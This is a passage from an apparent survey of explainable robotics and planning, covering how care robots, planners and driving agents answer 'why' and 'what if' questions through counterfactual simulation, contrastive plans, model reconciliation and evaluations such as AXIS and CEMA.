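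### What "if I fell down" leaves out

The user hasn't said where she falls, whether she can speak afterwards, whether the robot's way to her is clear, or whether the robot notices. Because the question mentions the fall, the simulation could easily start with her on the floor and the robot already aware of it, and would then show the robot setting off at once. In reality nobody would announce the fall, and a robot charging in the next room might do nothing for an hour.

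One way to fill in an incomplete description is to use defaults, as Kunze and Beetz do for physical properties. Rosa and colleagues' prompt tells the language model to choose the "most literal and canonical interpretation". Defaults are quick and don't bother the user, but they can be misleading if the robot doesn't mention them. An obvious default for a what-if question is that everything else stays as it is now. But when a user asks what the robot would do if she fell, she is awake and talking, and there may well be nothing between her and the robot. The robot would therefore simulate a fall after which she can still talk and it can easily reach her, and would give her a reassuring answer that applies only to that kind of fall.

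The robot could also ask the user. When a user told Mavridis and Roy's arm to touch "the red one" and there were two, it pointed to each and asked which one the user meant. A care robot could ask, "Do you mean here or in the bathroom?" Asking works for details the user has in mind but hasn't said, but not for whether she would be able to speak after the fall, because she doesn't know. Too many questions would be tiresome, so the robot should ask only when the answer would change what it does.

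When the description leaves out details that nobody can know in advance, the robot can complete it in several ways and simulate each one. Kunze and Beetz similarly suggest testing a plan by running it repeatedly with the objects and the robot in slightly different positions.

In an invented example, the user has specified a fall in the living room, 4 metres from the robot, which the robot notices immediately. It moves at 0.5 metres per second, so it needs 8 seconds to reach her. Its controller makes it go to her, ask if she is hurt, and wait 20 seconds for a reply. If she doesn't reply, it phones her daughter. If something blocks its path, it phones from where it is.

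| Situation | Probability | What the simulated robot does |
|---|---|---|
| She answers | 0.6 | Reaches her after 8 seconds and does what she asks |
| She doesn't answer | 0.3 | Reaches her after 8 seconds and phones her daughter after 28 |
| The path is blocked | 0.1 | Stops after 4 seconds, halfway there, and phones her daughter |

If the robot simulated only the most likely situation, it might say, "I'd be with you in eight seconds and do whatever you asked." That answer would be wrong 40% of the time. It leaves out the phone call, which the robot would make in the other two situations (probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4), when she most needs help. Averaging the three runs would not solve the problem, because phoning and not phoning have no sensible average.

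A conditional answer is hardly any longer: "I'd try to reach you and ask if you were hurt. If I couldn't get to you, or you didn't answer, I'd phone your daughter." This answer is true in all three situations. It also stays true if the probabilities are wrong, which matters because they would probably be guesses.

The robot should work through the situations one by one instead of picking them at random. In ten random runs, the chance of never meeting the blocked path is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 runs. If a simulation takes as long as the events in it, as in the estimate for the e-puck's laptop, the three runs in the table take 40 seconds in total, while 29 random ones take six to seven minutes on average.

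Three situations are manageable, but the number grows quickly. Ten unstated facts that could each be true or false give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Many would make no difference to what the robot does, and it could group those together before answering. Timelines like Kunze and Beetz's would help, because a program can compare short lists of facts much more easily than raw logs. The answer can still cover only the possibilities that somebody has thought to include. For example, if nobody has listed a flat battery, the robot will say it will come even when its battery is too flat for it to move.

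## How do planning systems answer "why" and "what if"?

The e-pucks choose one destination at a time. Many other robots use a program called a planner to work out a whole sequence of actions before they start. The planner takes a planning model, in which each action has preconditions, effects and a cost, and searches for a sequence with a low total cost that reaches the goal. Because the model is explicit, a robot can change one fact in it, run the planner again and see what difference that makes.

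In an invented example, a care robot in the kitchen has to take a woman's medicine to her bedroom. Route A goes round by the hall. Route B cuts through the study, but the study door is locked. The model has three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take route A | Robot in kitchen | Robot in bedroom | 12 |
| Take route B | Robot in kitchen, study door unlocked | Robot in bedroom | 9 |
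| Fetch the key and unlock the door | Robot in kitchen | Study door unlocked | 5 |

The cheapest plan is route A, at a cost of 12. Going through the study would cost 5 + 9 = 14.

If the woman asks, "What would you do if the study door were unlocked?", the robot adds that fact to a copy of the starting state and runs the planner, which now chooses route B at a cost of 9. This is Winfield's procedure with a planner in place of the simulator. The simulated robot in the e-puck's engine apparently couldn't make the real robot's choices, but here the same program makes the decisions and answers the question. The answer is still only a plan, though, and she couldn't tell from it that the robot would have to plan again if it found a chair in its way in the study.

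"Why didn't you go through the study?" is harder to answer, because the question doesn't tell the robot which fact to change.

### What explainable planning is for

When most work on explainable AI dealt with neural networks, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argued in *Explainable Planning* that planners were well placed to explain themselves. Planning models describe what actions do, not how to choose between them, a principle the computer scientist Drew McDermott summed up as "axioms, not advice". A user can therefore understand the model without knowing how the planner works.

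They list six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do something else?
- Why is your plan better than mine?
- Why can't you do that?
- Why do you need to plan again now?
- Why don't you need to plan again now?

Fox and colleagues hold that someone who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that she lacks and thinks the system has. The answer "Because it got me closer to the goal" does not give her that knowledge, since it is true of almost any action.

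In one example from Fox and colleagues, two rovers collect rock, soil and pictures. In the planner's solution, Rover0 takes the rock sample, Rover1 does the rest, and the mission takes 53 units of time. A user who asks why Rover0 takes the sample can already see that Rover0 needs it to send the rock data later, so they read the question as "why not Rover1?" They remove Rover0's sampling action from the model and run the planner again. The new plan takes 63 units, so the answer is that the alternative is slower.

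In the new plan Rover1 does everything, which the user might also find odd. When Fox and colleagues required Rover0 to do something, the planner sent it on a pointless drive and still left all the work to Rover1. It did this because Rover0 can't reach the soil and only Rover1 carries the right camera for the picture, and both facts were already in the model. Comparing two plans can show that an alternative is worse without showing the user why.

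### From a question to a hypothetical plan

Long and Magazzeni, with Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, later developed this idea into a general procedure in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). They treat a why-question as contrastive, of the form "why A rather than B?" B is the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind.

People often leave the foil out, which can lead to misunderstandings. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who explained that he robbed banks because "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

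In the example of the two routes, their procedure would go like this:

1. The woman asks, "Why did you take route A rather than route B?"
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint, which is that the plan must include route B.
3. It builds the constraint into a copy of the model. It adds a new fact, "robot has taken route B", which is false at the start. Taking route B makes it true, and the goal now requires it. The result is a hypothetical planning model.
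4. The original planner solves this model. It has to include route B, so it fetches the key first, at a total cost of 14.
5. The program checks the new plan against the original model and shows both plans side by side, with the differences in colour.

The robot could say, "Going through the study would have cost 14 instead of 12 because I would have had to fetch the key."

If Π is the original model and φ is the constraint, every plan for the hypothetical model Π × φ is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ. Adding the constraint can only rule plans out, so the robot never justifies its choice by comparing it with a plan that is impossible under Π.

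The planner itself needs no changes. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) argues for keeping it unchanged because users in safety-critical work would not accept an explanation from a planner or model other than the ones they already trust.

The program adds different constraints for other questions. To forbid an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start, that the action makes false, and that the goal requires. To confine an action to certain hours, it adds a precondition that holds only during those hours. To replace one action with another at a particular moment, it follows the original plan up to that moment, carries out the user's action instead, and plans again from the resulting state.

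Krarup and colleagues illustrate replacement with two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, that must deliver two pallets. A robot has to set up a shelf before a pallet can go on it, and can't do this while carrying a pallet. A user asks why Tom sets up a shelf when it could pick up the pallet next to it. If Tom did that, both robots would be holding pallets with no shelf ready, and neither could ever put its pallet down. In this case, the failure to find a plan explains the original choice well.

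Forcing an action into a plan can also produce pointless behaviour, like Rover0's drive. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to set up a shelf that the deliveries didn't need, Tom set it up and the robots then made their deliveries as before. The plan took 23 units of time instead of 20. When they also required the action to contribute to the goal, Tom put a pallet on the extra shelf, picked it up again and delivered it, and the plan took 29 units. A user who had a sensible purpose in mind for that shelf would learn little from either plan.

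### What people ask and how long the answers take

To find out what users want to know, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. All but 11 began with "why". They sorted the questions as follows:

| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than another? | 35 |
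| Why is this action missing, rather than included? | 17 |
| Why are these two actions in this order, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Why is this action outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does this action happen now, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why doesn't this action happen within a certain period? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

The procedure can handle every category but the last, or about 90% of the questions. However, the largest category depends on the researchers interpreting "why is this action in the plan?" as "why is it included rather than left out?" The questioner may have had a particular replacement in mind, in which case a plan without the action doesn't answer her question.

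The study also seems to conflict with Wachowiak and colleagues' survey about household robots, whose participants rated why-questions among the least important. But Krarup and colleagues' participants knew what the robots could do and were looking at a finished plan, while someone who has just acquired a robot has more basic questions.

A planner's answers are of little use if they take too long. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 questions about 12 standard planning problems and gave the planner three minutes to answer each, or six for questions about one hard problem. For every problem, the median answer took less than four seconds longer to produce than the original plan, and for one problem it took less time. The planner found no plan for 86 of the questions. It failed most often when it had to plan without a particular action, finding no plan for 30 of 120 such questions, and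 this is the kind of question that people asked most often.

Users may also ask a series of questions, each adding constraints. In a further test on 30 problems, the planner could still find a plan after twelve successive questions in 20 of them. It had failed by the fifth question in only three, and five is about as many as people asked in practice.

When the planner finds nothing, the user can't tell whether her alternative is impossible or the planner stopped before finding a plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that combine separate actions, such as opening a valve, with quantities that change continuously, such as a water level. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system has a plan. Sarwar uses bounded reachability analysis, which examines the states the system can reach within set limits, to prove in some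 cases that there is no plan. A robot could then tell the user whether it has proved her alternative impossible or has only failed to find a plan.

Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people liked the explanations. Twenty volunteers questioned the warehouse plan. Half saw the new plans with the differences marked in colour and the costs highlighted, and the other half saw them without these aids. The first group typically answered "somewhat agree" when asked whether the explanations were satisfying, and the second group "neutral". Since both groups received hypothetical plans, this is evidence for the highlighting and not for the method as a whole. People can also be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. Several volunteers wanted more than a comparison, and one expected a good explanation to show "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

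### Correcting the user's model

A user may need only one missing fact to understand a plan. The woman expected the robot to take route B because she thought the study door was unlocked. She believed route B cost 9 and route A cost 12, so she thought the robot had chosen badly. Once she hears that the door is locked, she can work out why the robot took route A.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) developed model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They object that earlier planners explained their decisions in a "soliloquy", entirely in terms of their own models. Their method compares the robot's model with the user's and searches for the smallest correction to the user's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in both models.

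Their definition uses the following notation:

- M_R is the robot's planning model and M_H is the user's.
- C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M. It is infinite if the plan doesn't work in that model.
- C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M.
- Γ(M) is the model written out as a set of single facts, such as "the door is unlocked at the start" or "route B costs 9".

The robot's plan π is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R). An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_H into a new model M′. Every change must bring M_H closer to M_R, which prevents the robot from explaining itself with something it takes to be false. The explanation is complete if

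C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

and it is minimal if no other complete explanation changes fewer facts, that is, if it minimises the number of facts that appear in only one of Γ(M′) and Γ(M_H).

For the two routes, suppose the woman knows everything about the flat except that the door is locked. The calculation is short:

| | Cost of route A | Cheapest way using route B | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her model before | 12 | 9 | Route B |
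| Her model after "the door is locked" | 12 | 14 | Route A |

One change to her model is enough, so the minimal explanation is "the door is locked." With model reconciliation, she learns about the door and has to infer the cost of route B. Krarup and colleagues would instead force route B into the plan and show her the resulting actions and their cost, from which she can infer that the door is locked.

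To find a minimal explanation, a program starts from the user's model and corrects one fact, then two, and so on, checking each time whether the robot's plan has become optimal. Each check can require solving a planning problem. In experiments by Chakraborti and colleagues with simulated blocks, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three facts, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. But the explanations were much shorter than a full list of differences. In one set of problems with ten differences, one or two corrections were enough.

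A minimal explanation may leave the user with other false beliefs that cause trouble later. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in the arm makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this wonders why it tucks in its arm, and the minimal explanation is that it can't move otherwise. If she later learns that it also has to crouch, the plan will look wrong again, since she sees no separate crouching step. A slightly longer explanation adds that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. The plan then stays optimal in her model whatever else she learns about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues call such explanations monotonic.

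Several explanations can also be equally short. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some of them more than others, so counting facts is not a reliable way to choose between them.

### When the robot doesn't know what the user believes

Chakraborti and colleagues make the strong assumption that the robot has the user's model. Krarup and colleagues' method doesn't need that model. If the woman thinks the key is beside the study door, "the door is locked" won't satisfy her, because she will wonder why the robot didn't unlock it.

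Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, let the robot be uncertain about the user's beliefs. An explanation then has to raise the probability that the plan makes sense to her. They measure its explanatory gain as

gain = log₂(probability after the explanation ÷ probability before)

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the woman knowing that the door is locked and 0.5 to her knowing that the key is far away. If she doesn't know the key is far away, she thinks that fetching it costs only 1, which would make route B cost 10. Route A looks best to her only if she knows both facts. If the two are independent, the probability that she knows both is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

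| What the robot tells her | Probability that route A looks best to her | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fetching the key costs 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The door is locked | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Both | 1 | 3.3 |

If the robot has time for only one fact, it should mention the door. Ranking explanations by gain alone always favours one that fully answers the question, however unlikely the user finds it. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore also give some weight to how plausible she already finds the explanation, and have the robot point out which of her beliefs conflict with it. But for a new user, the probabilities this method needs would be little more than guesses.

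A language model can make a formal model of the user unnecessary. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model identifies the action and the object in the question and searches the robot's models for the cause of the disagreement. It checks whether those models include that kind of object, whether the robot could perform the action now, whether it has located the object, and whether a precondition is unmet. If a user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", the system may find that the robot's models include green mugs but that it hasn't detected one.

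Besch and colleagues also drop the assumption that the robot is right. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system corrects the robot's model. The woman with the medicine might know that her daughter unlocked the study an hour ago. If she tells the robot, it should change its model, and its planner would then choose route B. Such a correction is easy when the explanation names the mistaken fact, so "Route B would have cost 14" is not enough unless the robot also mentions the key.

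### Questions in ordinary language

In Krarup and colleagues' program, users choose a type of question from a menu and fill in the names of the actions. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, put language models between the user and the planning software. One model identifies the type of question, and another translates the goals in it into logical formulas. The planning software then computes the explanation, and another model puts it into ordinary language.

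One planning system explains why a user's goals can't all be met. In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The system looks for minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that can't be achieved together but become achievable if any one of them is dropped. Here the only such set is dinner and the match. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system answers that they would have to skip the match.

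This division of labour makes sense even if a language model could produce a good plan itself, because the parent wants to know about the plan this software made. But the language model could still mistranslate the question, and the software would then correctly answer a different one. It would help if the system repeated its interpretation of the question back to the parent.

Fouilhé and colleagues found in a pilot study that people without expert knowledge often had trouble thinking of questions, so they added a language model that suggests some. A care robot could do the same by following "I took the hall" with "Would you like to know why I didn't go through the study?"

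### Justifying a plan without describing the search

All these answers justify the plan relative to the model, but they don't describe how the planner found it. Krarup and colleagues say their explanations can't address questions about the planning process. Route A's total of 12 is lower than route B's 14 whether the planner compared them carefully, stopped at the first route it found, or never considered the study. It may have worked out the figure of 14 only after the woman asked. Winfield's robots simulate the alternatives before they act, so a record of those simulations would describe how they decided.

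In an experiment by Krarup and colleagues, some random questions led the planner to a better plan than its original one. In the most striking case, replacing one action cut the plan's duration from about 256 units of time to 171. If the robot had said beforehand that it chose its original plan because no other was quicker, it would have been wrong, because its search had missed a quicker one. The procedure does at least expose such mistakes, since the user sees the better plan.

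Fox and colleagues would reply that people don't want a description of the search. Many planners choose actions by estimating the distance to the goal in a simplified version of the problem, and a sentence about these estimates would mean nothing to most users. Early expert systems, which drew conclusions from hand-written rules, had a similar problem. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) recount in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that these systems could list the rules that led to a conclusion, but the lists left out the system's general goals and strategy. The woman waiting for her medicine wants to know whether the robot had a good reason to avoid the study, and the locked door is one.

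Whether this reply succeeds depends on the planner. If the planner always finds the best plan, it will take route A when the door is locked and route B when it isn't, however it searches. The locked door then both justifies and explains the robot's choice. Chakraborti and colleagues assume a planner of this kind. Krarup and colleagues don't, because no algorithm can guarantee the best plan for every problem with the durations and quantities they deal with. When a planner stops early, its choice also depends on which plans it examined first. An engineer who wants to know why it missed a better plan needs a record of the search. The woman doesn't need the record, as long as the robot tells her that route A was the best plan it found and doesn't claim that it was the best possible.

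## How can a simulator explain a learned policy?

Many robots learn their controller, usually called a policy, by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and gradually come to favour those that earn more reward. The policy is often a neural network, which contains no readable precondition such as "study door unlocked" that a program could change before planning again. But engineers can still run the policy in a simulator with the study locked and then unlocked. If the simulated robot turns back only when the study is locked, the lock matters to the policy, even if nobody can find it in the network.

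*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which situations to simulate and to turn the results into an answer. Its system, AXIS, explains why cars in a driving simulator behave as they do. AXIS needs only a simulator in which it can force an agent to take certain actions and then let the simulation continue, so it should work for any learned policy. In the experiments, however, the cars used planners based on Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible futures and favours actions that turn out well, so AXIS has not yet been shown to explain a neural network.

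### One question, step by step

The language model can send the simulator four kinds of query:

| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| add | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and destination |
| remove | Takes a vehicle out of the simulation |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out certain manoeuvres from a given time |
| what | Returns a vehicle's state or action at a given time |

In one scenario, car 0 approaches a junction in the right-hand lane. Car 1 cuts in front of it from the left and brakes hard to turn right. Car 0 moves to the left lane. Four seconds into the drive, the user asks, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" AXIS would proceed roughly as follows, with queries reconstructed from tests that two of the language models cite in their answers.

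1. AXIS retrieves what car 0 has observed so far and converts it to text, with names such as "give way" for whole sequences of steering and braking. It gives this to the language model along with the question.
2. The language model sends a whatif query in which car 0 stays in its lane. AXIS rewinds the simulation, forces car 0 to stay, and lets the other cars react. Car 0 has to slow down a lot.
3. The language model receives the new positions, speeds and manoeuvres, and car 0's rewards for things like reaching its destination quickly. It writes a first explanation.
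4. In the next round, it removes car 1. Car 0 now stays in its lane of its own accord, and the language model revises its explanation.
5. After ten rounds, or earlier if it replies "DONE", the language model writes a final explanation based on everything so far.

These tests are good evidence that car 0 moved because of car 1, but they don't show whether it was avoiding a collision or a delay. Removing car 1 removes both the danger and the delay, so this test can't distinguish between them. Llama's explanation was that car 0 probably wanted to avoid a conflict or make space, while o4-mini's was that it wanted to keep its speed. The paper's description of the scenario supports o4-mini's explanation.

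AXIS also runs only one simulation per query. Since tree search involves chance, car 0 might sometimes stay in its lane even with car 1 there. To rule this out, AXIS could rerun the original situation several times unchanged.

### What the evaluation found

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on 22 questions about ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five language models answered each question with the simulator and without it. Another language model, Claude 3.5, acted as judge. It compared each explanation with an expert's description of the scenario and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to predict car 0's destination and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options each time. The table gives the results without and with the simulator:

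| Language model | Correctness | Destinations predicted (of 22) | Next manoeuvres predicted (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

The researchers report that perceived correctness rose by at least 7.7% for every model and that destination predictions improved by at least 23% for four of them. These are relative gains, with the 7.7% being GPT-4.1's rise from 3.00 to 3.23 and the 23% being three more correct answers out of 22. The researchers call the results for next manoeuvres improved or comparable, but three models did somewhat worse. With no explanation at all, the judge got about 12 of 22 right on both tasks, so explanations written without the simulator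 hardly helped it. Llama's explanations seem to have misled it about the next manoeuvre.

The comparison also favours AXIS because its scores come from its best round, which the researchers picked using the judge's ratings, while the explanations without a simulator got one attempt. The appendix gives averages over all rounds. Weighted by the number of questions, AXIS's average correctness scores are still 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than the scores without a simulator for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini, but level for Llama and slightly lower for DeepSeek-R1. These averages may understate AXIS's performance because they include explanations written after only one or two simulations. Scoring only the final explanations would be fairer.

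Correctness didn't always improve with more rounds. It dropped at round seven, when Llama tended to remove a vehicle it hadn't tested before and base its whole explanation on the result. Correctness mostly recovered in the next round. Models with up to 7 billion parameters couldn't do the task and copied text from the prompt instead.

Gyevnár and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's low correctness to its failure to use the whatif and remove queries. But DeepSeek-V3 also scored lowest without the simulator, and its gain with the simulator was the second largest, so its choice of queries may not be the cause.

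They also measured how much each part of the input contributed to correctness, using GPT-4.1 and Llama on three scenarios. Including the names of manoeuvres helped both models. GPT-4.1 made better use of the raw positions and speeds, while Llama did better when it had to be concise. The researchers used these results to choose the input for the larger and smaller models. The three scenarios were also part of the main test, so this choice may have slightly inflated the main results.

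### What a language model can judge

A language model can apply the same instructions to hundreds of explanations, which would be expensive to do with people. Its predictions are the most convincing part of this evaluation because they can be checked against the right answers from the simulator.

The correctness score depends on the expert descriptions. One of the ten gives the wrong direction for a lane change, left instead of right, so the judge may have marked down correct explanations. The planner's designers can say with some confidence why the car changed lanes, but nobody could do the same for a neural network. A high score there would only mean that the explanation agreed with an expert's guess.

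The judge also rated how satisfying, complete, detailed and useful for trust the explanations were. With the simulator, these ratings fell for three of the five models. The judge often criticized the explanations for lacking exact times and distances, but the prompt had told the models to leave out raw data, and people might not miss it. The researchers plan to test whether people understand the explanations.

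### Causes from a hundred simulated worlds

Several of the same researchers had already built CEMA, a system that uses no language model, described in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023). To explain a similar lane change, CEMA rewinds to before the change and simulates 100 possible continuations, randomly varying the other cars' destinations and routes. It then compares the runs in which car 0 changes lanes with those in which it doesn't.

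To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA calculates for each kind of reward

effect = average reward with the lane change − average reward without it

and names the one with the largest effect. Suppose, in an invented example, that car 0 changes lanes in 60 of the runs and takes 14 seconds on average to reach its destination, compared with 18 seconds in the other 40. If there are no collisions in either group, CEMA will say that the purpose was to save time.

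To find what prompted the lane change, CEMA uses logistic regression to predict from the other cars' behaviour whether car 0 will change lanes. It selects the behaviour with the most weight, and a simple grammar program writes the sentence. CEMA's answers were "It will decrease the time to goal" and, when asked why, "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us." This identifies the delay, which AXIS can't do just by removing car 1.

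CEMA can also answer what-if questions. In another scenario, car 0 merges because vehicle 3 has stopped to let it in. When asked what would happen if vehicle 3 went straight on, CEMA answered, "We would slow down and give way."

The causes it identified matched the experts' in all four test scenarios, and it still found the main ones with 20 vehicles on the road. The explanations were also robust when the researchers made its predictions of other cars less accurate. They did not test it with an inaccurate copy of car 0's own planner, though that kind of error would matter more for a robot that explains itself.

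For CEMA, the researchers had to code each question by hand and decide in advance which features it could mention. With AXIS, the user can ask in ordinary language, and the language model can test one change at a time. If car 1 brakes only when it is about to turn, CEMA's statistics can't separate the effects of braking and turning, but AXIS could simulate the car braking without turning. However, CEMA uses 100 runs, so it is much less likely to mistake chance for a cause. People rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as explanations written by other people.

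### The same drive or a similar one?

"What if vehicle 1 hadn't changed lanes?" is a question about one particular drive. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two plausible simulations may differ in hidden conditions as well as in the decision under study. If they do, comparing them doesn't isolate the decision's effect.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat in a current. It proves that a world model trained only on what really happened can't answer such questions by itself, however much data it has. The proposed remedy is to start from the real outcome and add the difference between two predictions:

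estimate = real outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the real action)

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres east on its present course and 7 metres on another. The boat travels 12 metres on its present course because of a current that isn't in the model's inputs. Adding this 2-metre error to the prediction for the other course gives a corrected estimate of about 9 metres. In four simulated environments, this correction raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, but it can fail at sudden changes such as collisions.

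If the agent makes random choices, the explainer has to preserve those too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studied a language model that configures a mobile phone network at a user's request. To work out what would have happened if the user had asked for something else, the researchers reran the language model with the same random numbers and estimated the network's hidden conditions from the original episode. Their average error for data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when they reran the whole system with the new request.

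A care robot needs this method only for questions about a past episode, such as "What would you have done if I'd fallen this morning?" When it predicts how it would respond to a future fall, there is no past episode to preserve.

### What the agent expected to happen

A simulation shows what a policy does, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) want to explain an action by the future the agent expected from it. They argue that these expectations have to be stored during training because they can't in general be recovered later.

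The argument concerns agents that learn a value for each action, which is the total reward they can expect after taking it. In the counterexample, an agent can go from its starting point to state 1 or state 2, and neither move earns anything. In each state, the best next action earns 2 and the other earns 1, so both first moves have a value of 2. Someone who sees only that value can't tell which state the agent expects to pass through.

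Yau and colleagues have the agent learn a "belief map" alongside its values. The map records how often the agent expects to take each action in each state from now on. The agent updates both in the same way after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and H is the belief map for that choice. The reward is r, the next state is s′, and a′ is the best action in that state. The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and γ sets how much weight the future gets. The term 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state and action.

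If the map and Q both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing always gives exactly Q. In the example, with γ = 1, the map for the first move contains one visit worth 0 and one worth 2, for a total of 2. The map for the other move has the same total but shows a visit to state 2. The match with Q is guaranteed only for agents that keep their values in a table, because with neural networks the map is an approximation.

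Despite the proof, anyone can still run the finished policy in a simulator to see what it does. Yau and colleagues reply that the result can differ from what the agent learned to expect. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped taking cards too early because its map greatly exaggerated the risk of going over 21. Simulating games with the real odds would not have revealed that exaggeration.

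Suppose a care robot learned its way around while the study door was always locked, and can't see that somebody has since unlocked it. An accurate simulation would predict that the robot will go through the hall, but this would look senseless because the route through the study is quicker. A belief map could show that the robot expects to get stuck at the study door.

### Explanations from records

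In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) keep the entire training log of a simulated driving agent, so they can repeat its training updates without certain experiences and see whether its decisions change.

In one situation near a junction, the agent brakes and steers left instead of accelerating straight ahead. According to the log, it accelerated straight ahead in this situation in training episode 435 and left the road. Without that experience, it would prefer to go straight. For 46 of the 47 decisions they examined, the researchers found a small group of bad experiences, usually one or two, whose removal changed the decision. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed a decision.

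Many of the agent's choices were close to ties, which may be why so few experiences could change them. The method also requires an agent with a table of values, and Irfan and colleagues trained only one such agent. Repeating the updates from a fixed log doesn't show what the agent would have done if it had trained without those experiences, because it would have explored different situations.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains a trained policy using records of its behaviour. A language model translates a question such as "when will you do this?" into a database search, and a separate program groups the matching situations and describes them with a template. The researchers then turn these descriptions into rules, compare the rules' choices with the policy's, and let the rules control the agent. If the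 agent behaves differently, the explanation has left something out. This tests the explanation against the policy itself, without relying on a judge's opinion. But if the records contain no falls, the rules have to use the most similar recorded situation, which for a woman on the floor might be a woman in bed.

### Explaining oneself or being explained

In Winfield's proposal, the robot simulates and explains itself. In AXIS and CEMA, a second system simulates the agent and explains it, although CEMA's answers use "we". *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) also uses a second system, a language model that summarises a policy from recorded runs.

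A robot that explains itself can have better access to relevant information than a separate system would. It has its current sensor readings and exact software version, and it can store the random numbers behind its choices and the expectations it learned in training. A separate system has only what somebody gives it. AXIS received a lot, including the cars' planners and car 0's rewards, but an accident investigator might have only a video.

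An agent that has access may not use it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. Larger models did this better, but one way of prompting made the edits more like human explanations and less likely to change the decision.

A second system can test a robot without relying on the robot's model of itself. Suppose a care robot's vision software mistakes people on the floor for laundry. If the robot's internal model labels a simulated woman on the floor as a person, the robot will say that it would help her. A tester who ran the robot's complete software on realistic images of a fall could discover that it wouldn't. The tester could also compare robots from different manufacturers, or check a robot's answers before anyone relied on them.

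A second system can also make up a good explanation without learning anything about the agent. Without the simulator, DeepSeek-R1's explanations scored 3.73 for correctness, higher than three other models' explanations scored with it. DeepSeek-R1 had the record of the drive and presumably a lot of general knowledge about how people drive, which was often enough to produce a reason that matched the expert's. For a policy that drives unusually, the same knowledge could produce an equally convincing but wrong explanation.

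## How is a simulated run put into words?

Once the robot has simulated the fall, it has to turn the trace into something a person can follow. Take the run in which the user doesn't reply, with a robot that waits ten seconds for an answer before phoning her emergency contact, her daughter:

| Time | Event | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Robot detects the fall | The user's question, plus an assumption that the robot notices at once |
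| 1 s | Robot sets off | The controller |
| 9 s | Robot reaches her | The controller and the simulated room |
| 10 s | Robot asks if she is hurt | The controller |
| 20 s | She hasn't replied | An assumption |
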